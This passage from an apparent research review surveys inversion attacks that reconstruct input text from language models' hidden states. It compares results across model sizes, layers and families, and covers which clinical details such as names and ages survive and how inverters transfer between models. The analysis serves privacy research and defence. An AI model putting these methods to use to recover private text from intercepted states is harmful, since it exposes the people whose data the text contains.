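On coding prompts, the 70B model leads by 20 points at the best caps. Longer training helped the 8B inverter less on these prompts, so undertraining is less likely to explain this lead. But Dong and colleagues report only one score per cap, and their error margins cover only the variation between test texts. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the target.

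Their search-based attack, Token Basis Selection, also scored higher on the 70B model than on the 8B model, but the evidence is weaker. With identical settings, it reached a token F1 of 88.3 on the 70B model and 78.5 on the 8B model. The standard error was 5.2 points for the 70B model and 2.0 for the 8B model, which they tested on 25 texts. If scores varied equally between texts for both models, the 70B average comes from only about four texts. They probably used fewer texts because attacking the 70B model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory. Better settings raised the 8B score to 95.0 and then to almost 98, well above the only result for the 70B model.

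Dong and colleagues suggest that wider states may retain more information. Capacity alone can't explain the difference, because each state in full-sequence inversion only has to identify one token, which takes 17 bits. The T5 inverter also starts by reducing every state to 768 numbers, whatever its original width. A more plausible explanation is that a wider state leaves more room for a token's original embedding to stay separate from what the layers add.

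A researcher could test whether width explains the score by using a fixed random matrix to reduce the 70B model's states to 4,096 numbers before training the inverter. If the score hardly changed, width would be an unlikely explanation. An existing result already counts against it, since the search recovered more text from Qwen2.5 7B than from Llama 3 8B, even though Qwen's states are narrower, with 3,584 numbers each.

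### Targets from 3B to 24B

For single-state inversion, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B provide a closer comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B as the decoder and each target at its best layer, Zhao and colleagues report a Rep2Text ROUGE-1 of 0.46 for the 3B model and 0.48 for the 8B model. The 8B model also scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher at each of six matched depths. This consistency is better evidence of a difference than any single gap, since each gap is small enough to come from chance differences between training runs.

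The decoder was a copy of the larger target, but this probably didn't cause that target's lead, because the 3B model also scored 0.46 when it decoded its own states. Meta made the 3B model by cutting down the 8B model and training the result to imitate larger ones. Because of this shared origin, the two lack some of the usual differences between models, but a 3B model trained from scratch might behave differently.

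In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues used the same small decoders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral Small 24B, choosing the best layer for each combination. After supervised training, a Qwen3 4B decoder scored 0.389 on the 8B target's states and 0.411 on the 24B target's. A Qwen3 0.6B decoder scored higher on the 8B target (0.348) than on the 24B target (0.325). One round of preference training removed the gap between targets for the 0.6B decoder and widened the 24B target's lead to 0.031 for the 4B decoder.

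Zhao and colleagues also used Qwen3 4B as a target in that study, and it scored about 0.29 when it decoded its own states. With Qwen3 4B as the decoder for every target, scores rise with target size from 4B to 8B to 24B. But each target comes from a different model family, and they inverted the 4B target at only one layer, while they could choose among six for the others.

The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI would allow a cleaner test of the effect of model size, because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same texts in the same order.

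### How the layer changes the ranking of families

In the first version of Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues compared target models at layer 10 and concluded that Mistral 7B's states were the easiest to invert. Mistral scored 0.52 on ROUGE-1 and Gemma 7B scored 0.49. The researchers later trained inverters on more layers of each model, and Gemma's best layer scored higher than Mistral's, 0.64 to 0.55.

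The table gives the later ROUGE-1 scores on 16-token Wikipedia passages at roughly equal relative depths. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have 32 layers, and the other two models have 28.

| Layer (of 32 / of 28) | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 / 9 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 15 / 13 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
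| 20 / 18 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 25 / 22 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 30 / 26 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Gemma's scores rise steeply in the upper layers, where the other models' scores fall. Its best layer is the highest one tested, so its scores could peak in a layer above that. Hidden-state width doesn't explain Gemma's lead, because its states have 3,072 dimensions, the same as those of Llama 3.2 3B, which has the lowest scores in the table.

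The later version reports 0.51 for Gemma at layer 10 and 0.53 at layers 9 and 13. Each layer has its own adapter, so the dip of 0.02 may be only training noise. The original gap of 0.03 at one layer was therefore not strong evidence that Mistral is easier to invert than Gemma.

Gemma's lead also depends on the measure. At its best layer, Gemma has the highest structure rating of the four models, 0.71, but its entity rating is 0.64 and its topic rating 0.86. Mistral reaches 0.75 for entities and 0.92 for topic, and Llama 3.1 8B reaches 0.74 and 0.91. Perhaps Gemma's inverter reproduces some passages almost perfectly and misses others completely. In the first comparison at layer 10, topic ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.15 for Mistral, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the ratings varied at layer 26.

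The evidence that Mistral 7B is easier to invert than Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger. Mistral leads at all six depths, by 0.04 to 0.09. It also leads by 0.05 on passages of up to 32 tokens when Qwen2.5 14B is the decoder, and by 0.01 when Vec2Text's first-guess model does the inversion.

Tokenization may account for part of Mistral's lead. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, a quarter as many as Llama's, so it splits the same English text into more tokens. If each passage is 16 tokens long by the target model's own tokenizer, the Mistral passages contain less text, perhaps by 10% to 15%. That would raise Mistral's score by about 0.02 or 0.03, based on how Rep2Text's scores fall with length. Gemma has the largest vocabulary of the four, so the same effect would lower its score relative to the others. Cutting each text after the same word for every model would remove the problem.

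Ministral 8B, a newer model from Mistral's makers, gave the opposite result. It was much harder to invert than Llama 3.1 8B in Li and colleagues' single-state tests. Those tests used layer 15 of both models, and the researchers tried only one other layer because training each inverter took a lot of compute. Gemma's scores show that a ranking based on one layer can be very misleading.

The right layer for comparing models depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to recover as much text as possible can use each model's best layer. A company that splits a model between a device and a server has already fixed the layer whose states leave the device, so it needs the scores for that layer.

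### Attention biases in Qwen

Dong and colleagues' search reached a token F1 of 98.9 on long coding prompts with Qwen2.5 7B. With Llama 3 8B, its best scores were 92.1 and 94.5 on two sets of such prompts. The Qwen prompts were probably shorter on average, because the Qwen tests drew on the 50 longest prompts while the Llama tests used the 25 longest in each set.

Dong and colleagues looked for a cause in the design of the two models. They ruled out width, because the widths are similar, and the number of parameters up to the middle layer, which is 3.8 billion for Qwen2.5 and 4 billion for Llama 3. The main remaining difference they found is in attention. Both models multiply each state x by trained matrices to get three vectors, called the query, key and value. Qwen2.5 then adds a trained constant, or bias, to each one. For the query q:

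Llama 3: q = W_q · x

Qwen2.5: q = W_q · x + b_q

Dong and colleagues suspect that these biases amplify features of the text in the hidden states and so make inversion easier. They did not test this because doing so would require pretraining a version of Llama with biases.

The hypothesis has little support so far. A bias is the same for every text, so it adds no information about the input, but it could change which tokens receive the most attention or make the search more stable. The models also differ in vocabulary, in the number of layers before the inverted state (14 in Qwen2.5 and 16 in Llama 3) and in training texts, which Dong and colleagues assume have no effect.

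Researchers could test the hypothesis with less compute by pretraining two small models that differ only in their biases. They could also run the same search on Qwen3, whose designers removed the biases. Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in other ways too, but if the search worked equally well on it, the biases would probably not be the cause.

### Models specialised in code or medicine

Dong and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on much more code. Their search exactly reproduced 64% of long coding prompts from the coding model's hidden states, but only 13% from the general model's. They conclude that specialisation in code makes hidden states more vulnerable to inversion.

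Exact match exaggerates the difference between the coding model and the general one, because their token F1 scores were close, at 99.8 and 98.9. For a 400-token prompt, these scores correspond to roughly 0.8 and 4.4 errors. If errors were independent, the search would reproduce about 45% of such prompts exactly for the coding model and 1% for the general one.

The two models' scores may also come from different sets of prompts. The coding model's 64% fits 32 out of 50 prompts, but the general model's unrounded score of 12.9% fits 4 out of 31 and no whole number out of 50. The gap in exact match is still too large to be chance, though differences between the prompts could explain some of it.

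It is also unclear why the coding model was easier to invert. Dong and colleagues found that errors on coding prompts were mostly in the written description of the problem and rarely in the code. Better knowledge of code would not obviously prevent those errors. Testing both models on medical prompts would show whether the coding model is easier to invert in general or only on coding prompts.

Their other experiment on tuning tests an attacker who lacks the target model's weights. The attacker trains a surrogate, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, to produce the same hidden states as the target on about 9,500 texts, and then runs Token Basis Selection on the surrogate. One target was a medical model fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's next release.

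At the best settings, the search reached a token F1 of 43.4 on counselling questions for the medical model and 30.8 for Llama 3.1. On coding prompts, the scores were 29.6 and 16.7. Dong and colleagues infer that Llama 3.1's extensive post-training protects text better than ordinary fine-tuning does. At two other settings, however, the search scored four or five points lower on counselling questions for the medical model than for Llama 3.1.

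These scores depend heavily on how well the surrogate imitates the target. If the surrogate produces different states from the target even for the correct text, the search can return a wrong text whose surrogate states match the observed ones better. Llama 3.1 may differ more from Llama 3 than the medical model does. A trained inverter reached a token F1 of 97 on short instructions when given Llama 3.1's own states, so the low surrogate scores don't show that Llama 3.1 is hard to invert.

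### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The effect of instruction tuning on trained inverters is unknown. No published study appears to have trained the same hidden-state inverter on both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Rep2Text used only base models as targets, while Dong and colleagues and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* used tuned ones. Comparing their results can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the studies also used different inverters, texts and measures.

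Studies that reconstruct prompts from a model's outputs have compared base and chat models, with conflicting results. *Language Model Inversion* reports slightly better reconstruction from the next-token probabilities of the base Llama 2 7B (BLEU 59) than from those of its chat version. It suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, may reduce the information in those probabilities.

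Nazir and colleagues also found chat models harder to invert. They observed that base models often repeat the hidden prompt word for word, while chat models tend to paraphrase it. By contrast, *PTP* (2026), which trains a model to recover prompts from written responses, reported better reconstruction from a chat version of Qwen than from the base version. This may be because a chat model's answer addresses the request directly, while a base model may continue the text in any direction.

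None of these results predicts what happens with hidden states. Repetition and paraphrase affect the text a model generates, but the prompt's hidden states are computed before generation starts. Tuning could also change the output probabilities greatly while barely changing the states in the lower layers.

Some evidence suggests that tuning leaves hidden states fairly similar. Dong and colleagues trained a small network to compress and rebuild the states of Llama 3, then applied it to other models. Its errors on most fine-tuned and merged versions of Llama 3 fell in a clearly different range from its errors on 13 unrelated models. This makes it less likely that tuning has a large effect on inversion, but similar states can still differ in details that an inverter needs.

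Even a clear drop in an inverter's score after tuning wouldn't show that the hidden states had lost the input text. Instruction tuning is further gradient training, so the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues should still apply.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

A sound test of the effect of instruction tuning would be to train the same inverter on every layer of a base model and of its instruction-tuned version. Llama 3.1 8B is a good candidate because both versions are public. They also have the same tokenizer, width and number of layers, so the texts, adapter and training schedule could be identical. Ministral 8B wouldn't work because it has no public base model, as Li and colleagues note.

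Each run would need several random seeds, since scores at neighbouring layers can differ by 0.02 for no apparent reason. The best layer for each version should be chosen using validation texts, and the final scores should come from separate test texts. Reporting the scores for all layers would also avoid the problem with Gemma, where the score from a single layer was misleading.

The test texts should include both encyclopedia passages and chatbot requests, because tuning might affect only the hidden states of requests. A tuned model normally receives a request between special markers, so the last token is a marker instead of a word from the request. Researchers should therefore run the base and tuned models on the bare text first, then on the text with markers.

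Training Rep2Text adapters for 32 layers of both versions with three seeds would take about 2,700 GPU-hours. Full-sequence inversion could take more. One run per layer for both versions would take over 6,000 GPU-hours with the inverter that Li and colleagues built from a copy of Llama. Using a smaller T5-base inverter or only some of the layers would reduce this.

If the tuned version scored lower only in layers near the top, tuning would probably have changed how the model prepares its next token. If the difference began in the lower layers, tuning would also have changed how the model represents its input. Repeating the test on Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which also have public base and tuned versions, would show whether the result holds beyond Llama. Testing each pair at six depths would take about 500 GPU-hours.

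## Which content survives and which is lost

Single-state inversion usually recovers the type of a detail but gets its value wrong, for example by writing a different year or a different singer's name. Full-sequence inversion mostly avoids this error, because each name has hidden states of its own. These errors are easy to miss in an average score, which doesn't show whether an inverter recovered a patient's name or only the words around it.

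### The right type with the wrong value

The pairs below come from Rep2Text, which Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages.

| Type of detail | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1825 in Wales | 1840 in Wales |
| Singer | Rob James (singer) | Mark Jones (singer) |
| Actor | Stanley Fields (actor) | John Allen (actor) |
| Place in a series | the second era | the third era |
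| Sports event | 2017 NCAA Division I Softball Tournament | 2018 NCAA Division I Women's Soccer Tournament |
| Dates of birth and death | 10 October 1851 – 4 May 1923 | 1 May 1845 – 6 March 1914 |

In the Wales passage, the inverter got 21 of the 23 words right. The two errors are both occurrences of the year. Rep2Text's entity ratings can't measure this kind of loss, because the judge model accepts one singer in place of another.

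The wrong values are often close to the right ones. Three of the published reconstructions contain the year 1840, where the originals had 1825, 1842 and 1843. The inverter may have recovered the approximate period and then output a round number within it.

One of these reconstructions suggests that the inverter got the subject's period from the hidden state. It turned a biography of Alessandro Guiccioli (1843–1922) into one of Gustave de Beaumont (1840–1921). The best-known Gustave de Beaumont, who toured America with Alexis de Tocqueville, lived from 1802 to 1866. If the decoder had based the dates on what it learned about Beaumont in training, it would probably have written those years.

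Wrong names can also be related to the right ones. From a list of four actors in Singaporean television, the inverter recovered one name and replaced the other three with the names of other actors in Singaporean television.

The researchers chose these examples and don't report the average error in the recovered years. Comparing that average with the error from always guessing a typical year would show how much information about the date survives.

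### Names and rare terms that survive

Some names survive because the rest of the text implies them. The inverter kept the names of the director and the writer in the passage about *Rush Hour 2* but left out Ross LaManna, who created the characters and probably appears less often in articles about the film. It also recovered the maker and model of the engines, Germaniawerft F46, from the stock description of a German submarine. That term is rare in English but easy to predict once the inverter has recognised the paragraph.

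Inverters are worse at recovering rare terms that the rest of the text doesn't imply. Another passage gave an album's catalogue number, VIRUS 10, and a singer's pseudonym, Jack Ladoga. The inverter recovered the fact that the band used pseudonyms but lost both details. It also added a guitarist who used his real name because nobody else in the band had a driver's licence.

A few cases break the pattern. In the first version of Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues tested the inverter on short clinical notes written by GPT-4.1-mini. It reproduced all of "A. Rogers, 71, admitted for pneumonia, stable vitals", although nothing else in the note implies the name or the age. It also recovered S. Evans, aged 59, but it turned Karen J., 41, into "Kaplan, M., 41", and an 80-year-old with dementia into a 70-year-old. An inverter can sometimes extract an exact name and age from a single hidden state, at least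 for texts of up to 16 tokens.

### Topic, wording and negation

The subject of a text survives better than its details. Before preference training, the inverter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao et al.) already scored 0.77 on the category of harmful requests, close to the ceiling of 0.85.

A reconstruction can keep a prompt's subject but lose an important detail. One user asked whether to take a new herb that an unaccredited health practitioner had recommended online as a cure for all illnesses. The reconstruction was about a friend who had started taking a supplement called NeuroBoost, and ended with "Should I try it?" The inverter kept the situation and the final question, but it invented a brand name and lost the warning sign, the practitioner's lack of accreditation.

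The frame of a sentence survives best in short texts with a standard form, such as a Wikipedia title followed by "may refer to". Most of the common words belong to the frame, so recovering them is weak evidence about whether the rest of the text survived.

Negation is a serious gap in the evidence because none of the usual measures scores it separately, and omitting a "not" barely lowers word overlap. If an inverter reconstructed "The museum in Oslo does not open on Sunday mornings" without the word "not", ROUGE-1 would still be 0.95.

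The few published examples include errors that change the meaning of the input. One clinical summary recorded that a patient had not had a flu vaccine that year, but the preference-trained inverter produced text about a past TB vaccination. In another case, a direct reader, which answers questions from the hidden state without reconstructing the text, was given a user's request for a podcast script on why women are inferior to men. It described this as a request for points on why women are better than men. Researchers could measure such errors by writing pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation and checking whether the reconstructions differ in the same way.

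### Scores for names and details

No published study of hidden-state inversion appears to break down errors by part of speech. The closest measure is anchor F1, but it combines names with numbers, and Zhao and colleagues report no matching scores for verbs or common nouns, so it can't show that names are recovered less accurately than other words. The program that finds the anchors already labels every word by part of speech, so a full breakdown would require no new training.

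The scores on detail and gist questions don't separate topics from values. A gist answer also needs correct values, since the grader gives no credit for the right category with the wrong specifics, and some detail questions ask about tone or the purpose of a request. The inverters' better performance on details than on gist therefore isn't clear evidence against the pattern. When Llama 3.1 8B decoded its own states before preference training, for example, it scored 0.500 on detail questions and 0.415 on gist questions.

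### A test with clinical summaries

The clinical test in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* is the most direct comparison of different types of detail. Zhao and colleagues started with notes that medical examinees had written about ten fictitious patients. Qwen3-32B rewrote each note as one sentence that gave the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and a key finding, in that order. The finding could be a medication, another symptom or part of the patient's history. The 250 sentences averaged 31 tokens.

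The inverter was a tuned Llama 3.1 8B that decoded its own layer-31 states. Qwen3-32B then used only the reconstruction to answer a question about each detail. The researchers also tested three direct readers: the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV), an Activation Oracle and LatentQA. The inverter's scores below were measured before preference training.

| | Inverter | UAV | Activation Oracle | LatentQA | No text |
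|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Age within two years | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Main complaint | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Key finding | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Correct name | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Invented name | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The last column shows the floor. The inverter closed 87% of the gap between floor and ceiling for sex, 36% for age, 31% for the main complaint and 11% for the key finding, but it never recovered a name.

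One summary described Ms Montgomery, aged 44, who had irregular periods and increasing hot flashes. The reconstruction described a 45-year-old woman with both symptoms but didn't name her. For a patient aged 67, the inverter wrote 65. Both ages count as correct because they are within two years of the true age, but an inverter that often writes ages such as 45 and 65 will sometimes be that close by luck. The floor may not fully account for these lucky matches, because it reflects only what Qwen3-32B guesses without any text.

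The key-finding score is the average grade over the 187 summaries that contained a key finding, not the share of findings recovered. A wrong finding of the right type still earns 0.25. For Ms Montgomery, the answer "irregular menses" earned 0.25 even though it repeated her main complaint. If any of the inverter's points came from partial credit like this, it fully recovered fewer than 11% of the findings.

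Distance from the last token doesn't explain these results. The key finding comes at the end of the sentence, closest to the state that the inverter decodes, yet only the name was recovered less well.

Ten patients are too few to estimate precise rates for patients in general. The 25 summaries of each patient share an age and a sex, so a single unusual patient can change a score by up to 0.10. The low scores for names are more reliable because the inverter failed on all ten patients.

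### Invented names

The direct readers nearly always gave a name, and it was nearly always wrong. LatentQA, for example, gave the correct name for 9% of the summaries and invented one for 90%.

Even the 9% isn't clear evidence that LatentQA extracted names from the states. One of the published summaries is about a Mr Smith, and both LatentQA and UAV called Ms Montgomery "Ms. Smith". If one patient in ten has the surname Smith, a reader that always answered "Smith" would be right 10% of the time. The floor of zero doesn't account for such guessing, because Qwen3-32B gave no names when it had no text.

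The count of invented names also includes initials and placeholders. The Activation Oracle output "NAME_1" twice in the three published examples, probably because anonymised chat messages in its training data contain that label. Nobody would mistake it for a patient's real name, so the 99% rate overstates how often an invented name would mislead someone.

Much of the difference between the inverter's 6% and the readers' 87% to 99% probably comes from how the systems work. The readers were trained on questions that should all have had an answer in the text, so their training did little to teach them to decline. The inverter can leave the name out, and Qwen3-32B can then answer that the text doesn't mention one.

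The inverter may leave names out partly because its training texts include scientific papers. Medical case reports describe patients without naming them, for example as a "45-year-old woman", and the published reconstructions have the same form. But this style can't fully explain the inverter's score of zero on names, because the direct readers did little better when asked for the name outright.

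The inverter invents other details more often than names. One summary described Mr Smith, a 17-year-old with chest pain. The reconstruction gave his exact age and no name, but described a sore throat, a fever and swollen lymph nodes in the armpit. All three direct readers added warfarin, a blood thinner that the summary doesn't mention. A low rate of invented names is therefore poor evidence that the rest of a reconstruction is accurate.

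After four rounds of preference training, the inverter gave the correct name for 3% of the summaries and an invented one for 10%. About one in four of the names it gave was right, compared with one in eleven for LatentQA, but this is based on only about eight correct names.

The preference-trained inverter and all three readers gave Mrs Wicks's name as "G" or "GD". Zhao and colleagues suggest that something in the hidden state decodes to these letters, although they don't match her name. Another possibility is that all four systems learned to give these letters because they shared training texts.

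### Why values are lost

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last-token state still determines the patient's name, so the question is why the name is so hard to extract with an inverter.

**Many values fit the same sentence.** An inverter that has recovered "may refer to" still has to choose among thousands of names. To recover a patient's sex, it usually has to choose between two values, and to recover an age to within two years, among perhaps fifteen. Complaints, findings and names have many more possibilities, and the inverter's scores fall in roughly that order, from sex down to names.

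Repetition in the input text could produce a similar order. The title "Ms", the word "female" and the irregular periods all indicate Ms Montgomery's sex, but only one word gives her surname.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could give the inverter the correct words up to the name, then compare the probability it assigns to the true name with those it assigns to other names. If the true name ranked far above chance but rarely came first, the hidden state would contain some information about the name, but not enough to outweigh the decoder's expectations.

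**The target model may not need the exact year or surname to predict the next word.** The Wales passage ends with "Prince of Wales –", just before the holder's name. The title was vacant in 1825 and 1840, so the approximate period is enough to predict what follows. Similarly, the word after a clinical summary probably depends more on the illness than on the surname.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and some evidence counts against it. The probing studies by Kim and by Feucht and colleagues found that information about earlier tokens becomes harder to extract in some layers and positions, but they didn't compare values the next word depends on with values it doesn't depend on. Contrary to the explanation, Zhao and colleagues' inverters answered detail questions about news and scientific texts best from late layers, where the next word's influence should be strongest.

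A direct test would use the same clinical sentence with two endings, one that requires the patient's name next and one that doesn't. If content survives because it is needed to predict what comes next, an inverter should recover the name more easily from the hidden states of the first version.

**Ordinary training gives a name no more weight than a comma.** This is the only one of the three explanations that researchers have tested, and the results suggest it is not the main cause. One round of preference training that rewarded only names and numbers raised anchor F1 only from 0.232 to 0.242, and a mixed reward with 70% of its weight on names and numbers reached 0.241.

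This test is limited because preference training can't reward a correct name that appears in none of the inverter's own candidates. A stricter test would give names and numbers more weight in supervised training, where the correct name is always the target.

### When each name has its own states

A full-sequence inverter can recover a name from the states at the name's own position. This is probably why Li and colleagues' full-sequence inverter got names and a date right in fragments where their single-state inverters changed them.

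Wan and colleagues found that when full-sequence inverters got a word wrong, the replacement was often close in meaning, such as "Person" for "People". On financial texts of 256 to 511 tokens, their inverter for Llama 2 7B scored only 51 out of 100 on F1 but 79 on embedding similarity to the original texts. The final embedding lookup may cause these near misses, because related words tend to have similar embeddings. A near miss on a common noun does little harm to the meaning, but one on a name could identify a different person.

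Search-based inversion can produce errors that are easier to notice. Dong and colleagues' search returned one date as "två017", which is visibly broken, whereas the error "1840 in Wales" looks like normal text. Neither study counts its errors by type of word or entity, so it isn't known whether names are recovered less accurately than other words when all the states are available.

### Names recovered from sentence embeddings

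Earlier research on sentence embeddings shows that an inverter can recover names from a single vector. In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on embeddings of hospital notes in which other researchers had put fake names where the real ones had been removed. Morris's team cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name.

| Recovered | First guess | After repeated correction |
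|---|---|---|
| First names | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| Last names | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full names | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Whole notes without error | 0% | 26.0% |

Most of the success with names came from repeated correction, which didn't help Vec2Text with last-token states. After correction, the system recovered far more full names than complete notes, so many of the remaining errors must have been in other words. It did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on detailed descriptions with terms such as "hypoxic". Its wrong names could still be close to the originals. In one note, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson", which might still identify her.

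*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) recovered 98% of ages and 99% of sexes from embeddings of clinical notes. In one note, its attack kept the patient's age, 59, and the abbreviation "pcm/icd", but changed "history" to "past". A more direct attack on the same note changed the age to 64 and replaced the heart condition with a different one. The correct age was recoverable from the embedding, so the direct attack itself caused the error in age.

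## Tests of inverters on other models, layers, languages and subject matter

An inverter is much more dangerous if it works on models and texts it wasn't trained on, because an attacker who intercepts hidden states can't choose what the text is about and may be unable to collect training states from the target model. Such an inverter would also help researchers, who now have to train a new one for nearly every model and layer they study.

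### Three meanings of transfer

Papers use "transfer" for three kinds of experiment. Let g_A be an inverter already trained on the states of model A, and let h_B be a hidden state from another model, B.

- Retrained adapter: x̂ = g_B(h_B), where g_B combines an existing decoder with a new adapter for B's states
- Unchanged inverter: x̂ = g_A(h_B)
- Aligned states: x̂ = g_A(M(h_B)), where the map M converts B's states into the form of A's

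Testing an inverter on model B reuses its training on model A only if the inverter is unchanged or the two models' states are aligned. Retraining the adapter requires a full set of text-state pairs from model B, so it is closer to building a second inverter.

In Rep2Text's "transfer experiments", Zhao and colleagues trained a new adapter for each pair of target model and decoder. They inferred from the good results across model families that the recoverable information is partly aligned across models. This is weak evidence, because an adapter with more than a hundred million weights could learn to convert states that aren't aligned at all. Zhao and colleagues also retrained the small Qwen decoders in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* for each target model.

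### Keeping a tuned decoder

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests whether part of the training can be reused across target models. Its system, UAV, answers questions about a text from the last token's hidden state. The researchers first train an adapter to reconstruct texts with a frozen decoder, then train the adapter and the decoder's LoRA matrices together to answer questions. For a new target model, they can keep the LoRA matrices fixed and train only a new adapter.

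The table shows how closely UAV's answers matched the reference answers, measured by BERTScore. Qwen3 4B was the decoder throughout.

| Target model | All parts trained for this target | LoRA from the other target, new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.344 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.369 | 0.346 |

Reusing the LoRA matrices didn't lower scores on Qwen's states and lowered them slightly on Llama's. But the matrices may encode little about hidden states. When the researchers kept them and removed the adapter's output, the decoder still did fairly well on classification questions but much worse on facts and gist. Apparently the matrices had mainly learned how to answer the questions, while the adapter, which needs retraining, supplied the content. The scores measure answers to questions, so they don't show how well a reused decoder would reconstruct text.

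The clearest benefit of using another model as the decoder is that training takes less compute. Training a 4B decoder took 2.7 GPU-hours per pass in the first stage and 11.6 in the second, compared with 7.1 and 26.5 for a 12B model that decoded its own states.

A decoder from another family can also fail. Li and colleagues inserted layer-15 states from Llama 3.1 8B directly into Ministral 8B, without an adapter, and trained Ministral to read them. Averaged over six kinds of factual question, Ministral answered 8% correctly, while a copy of Llama reading the same layer answered 61%. UAV's better results across families suggest that the missing adapter was the main problem, although the two studies addressed different questions.

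### An inverter used unchanged on a related model

In their comparison of training caps, Dong and colleagues trained inverters on middle-layer states from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them, unchanged, on those of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows scores out of 100 for the best cap, 256 tokens.

| Test texts | Token F1 | BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling questions | 78.6 | 53.1 | 94.5 |
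| Coding prompts | 40.6 | 2.1 | 84.0 |

These scores are close to the inverter's scores on Llama 3.1 itself, so the change of model doesn't explain the poor result on code.

This was an easy test, because the two models are close relatives with the same width, number of layers and vocabulary size. Even so, they differ enough that the search-based attack failed when it used Llama 3's weights on Llama 3.1's states. Token F1 was only 27.5 on counselling questions and 15.6 on coding prompts.

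The search and the inverter were transferred between the models in opposite directions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap on counselling questions is large. The search probably does worse because, with slightly wrong weights, a wrong text may match the observed states best, which also limits attacks through a surrogate. The inverter never computes how well a text matches the states, and its decoder tends to produce words that fit together.

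An unchanged inverter would probably fail on an unrelated model. It could accept states from Mistral 7B, which also have 4,096 numbers, but models that start from different random weights won't necessarily store the same information in the same coordinates. One might represent a city name mainly with a high value in coordinate 12, and the other with values across hundreds of coordinates. When Dong and colleagues plotted the states of several models of this width, models with a common pretrained ancestor clustered together, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 were clearly separate.

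### A rotation between models

If two models store similar information in different coordinates, a map might convert one model's states into the other's. *Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a very simple map works for factual recall.

Their experiment uses two models, a donor and a recipient. The researchers give the recipient the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". They take the donor's state at the word "France", convert it, and insert it in place of the recipient's state at "Germany". The transfer succeeds if the recipient then answers "Paris".

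For a donor state z_A, the converted state is:

ẑ_B = μ_B + s · R · (z_A − μ_A)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient. R is a rotation, which can include reflections and a change of width, and s is a single number that adjusts the overall scale. A direct calculation gives R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models have learned, so the map needs no gradient training.

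Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they inserted the recipient's own state for "France". Control maps, including random rotations, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible maps rarely helped. A small trained network beat the rotation in only one pair and did worse in 11.

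These results suggest that an inverter trained on one model could work on another without retraining if the new model's states were first rotated to match the old model's. However, Cheng and colleagues tested factual recall, not inversion, and inversion requires the converted states to preserve more information.

The recipient only has to identify France well enough to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights, so it could still answer correctly if the converted state lost almost everything else. An inverter also has to recover the other words and their order. A rotation that used only 256 directions from each model's states kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Much of the information needed for factual recall therefore fits into a small part of the state, and the exact wording of a passage may lie mostly outside that part.

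The states also differ. Cheng and colleagues fitted and applied their map on states from the last token of a subject's name in a short factual prompt. Rep2Text uses the state at the last token of a general passage, which may end anywhere. A map fitted on subject names might not suit those states.

A small experiment could test this directly. Researchers could fit a rotation from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand Wikipedia passages, use it to convert Mistral's states for new passages, and decode the results with the existing Rep2Text adapter for Llama. Scores near those for Llama's own states would show that the inverter transfers, while scores near those of an inverter trained on unrelated texts would show that the rotation loses information required for inversion.

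### The nearest test uses sentence embeddings

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, ran this kind of test on sentence embeddings. They trained a decoder on 150,000 texts and their embeddings from one model, FLAN-T5. To attack another embedding model, they collected up to 1,000 texts with embeddings from both models and fitted a matrix W that minimises:

‖E_A − E_B · W‖²

Each row of E_A is FLAN-T5's embedding of one text, and the same row of E_B is the other model's embedding of that text. The decoder stays unchanged and receives each new embedding multiplied by W.

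The decoder kept most of its accuracy on embedding models it had not seen in training. It reached a ROUGE-L of 54 out of 100 on FLAN-T5's own embeddings. With 1,000 pairs to fit the map, it scored between 38 and 46 on six other embedding models, including 41 on two commercial models from OpenAI. Random embeddings scored 7. Vec2Text, trained from scratch on the same number of pairs, reached at most 17.

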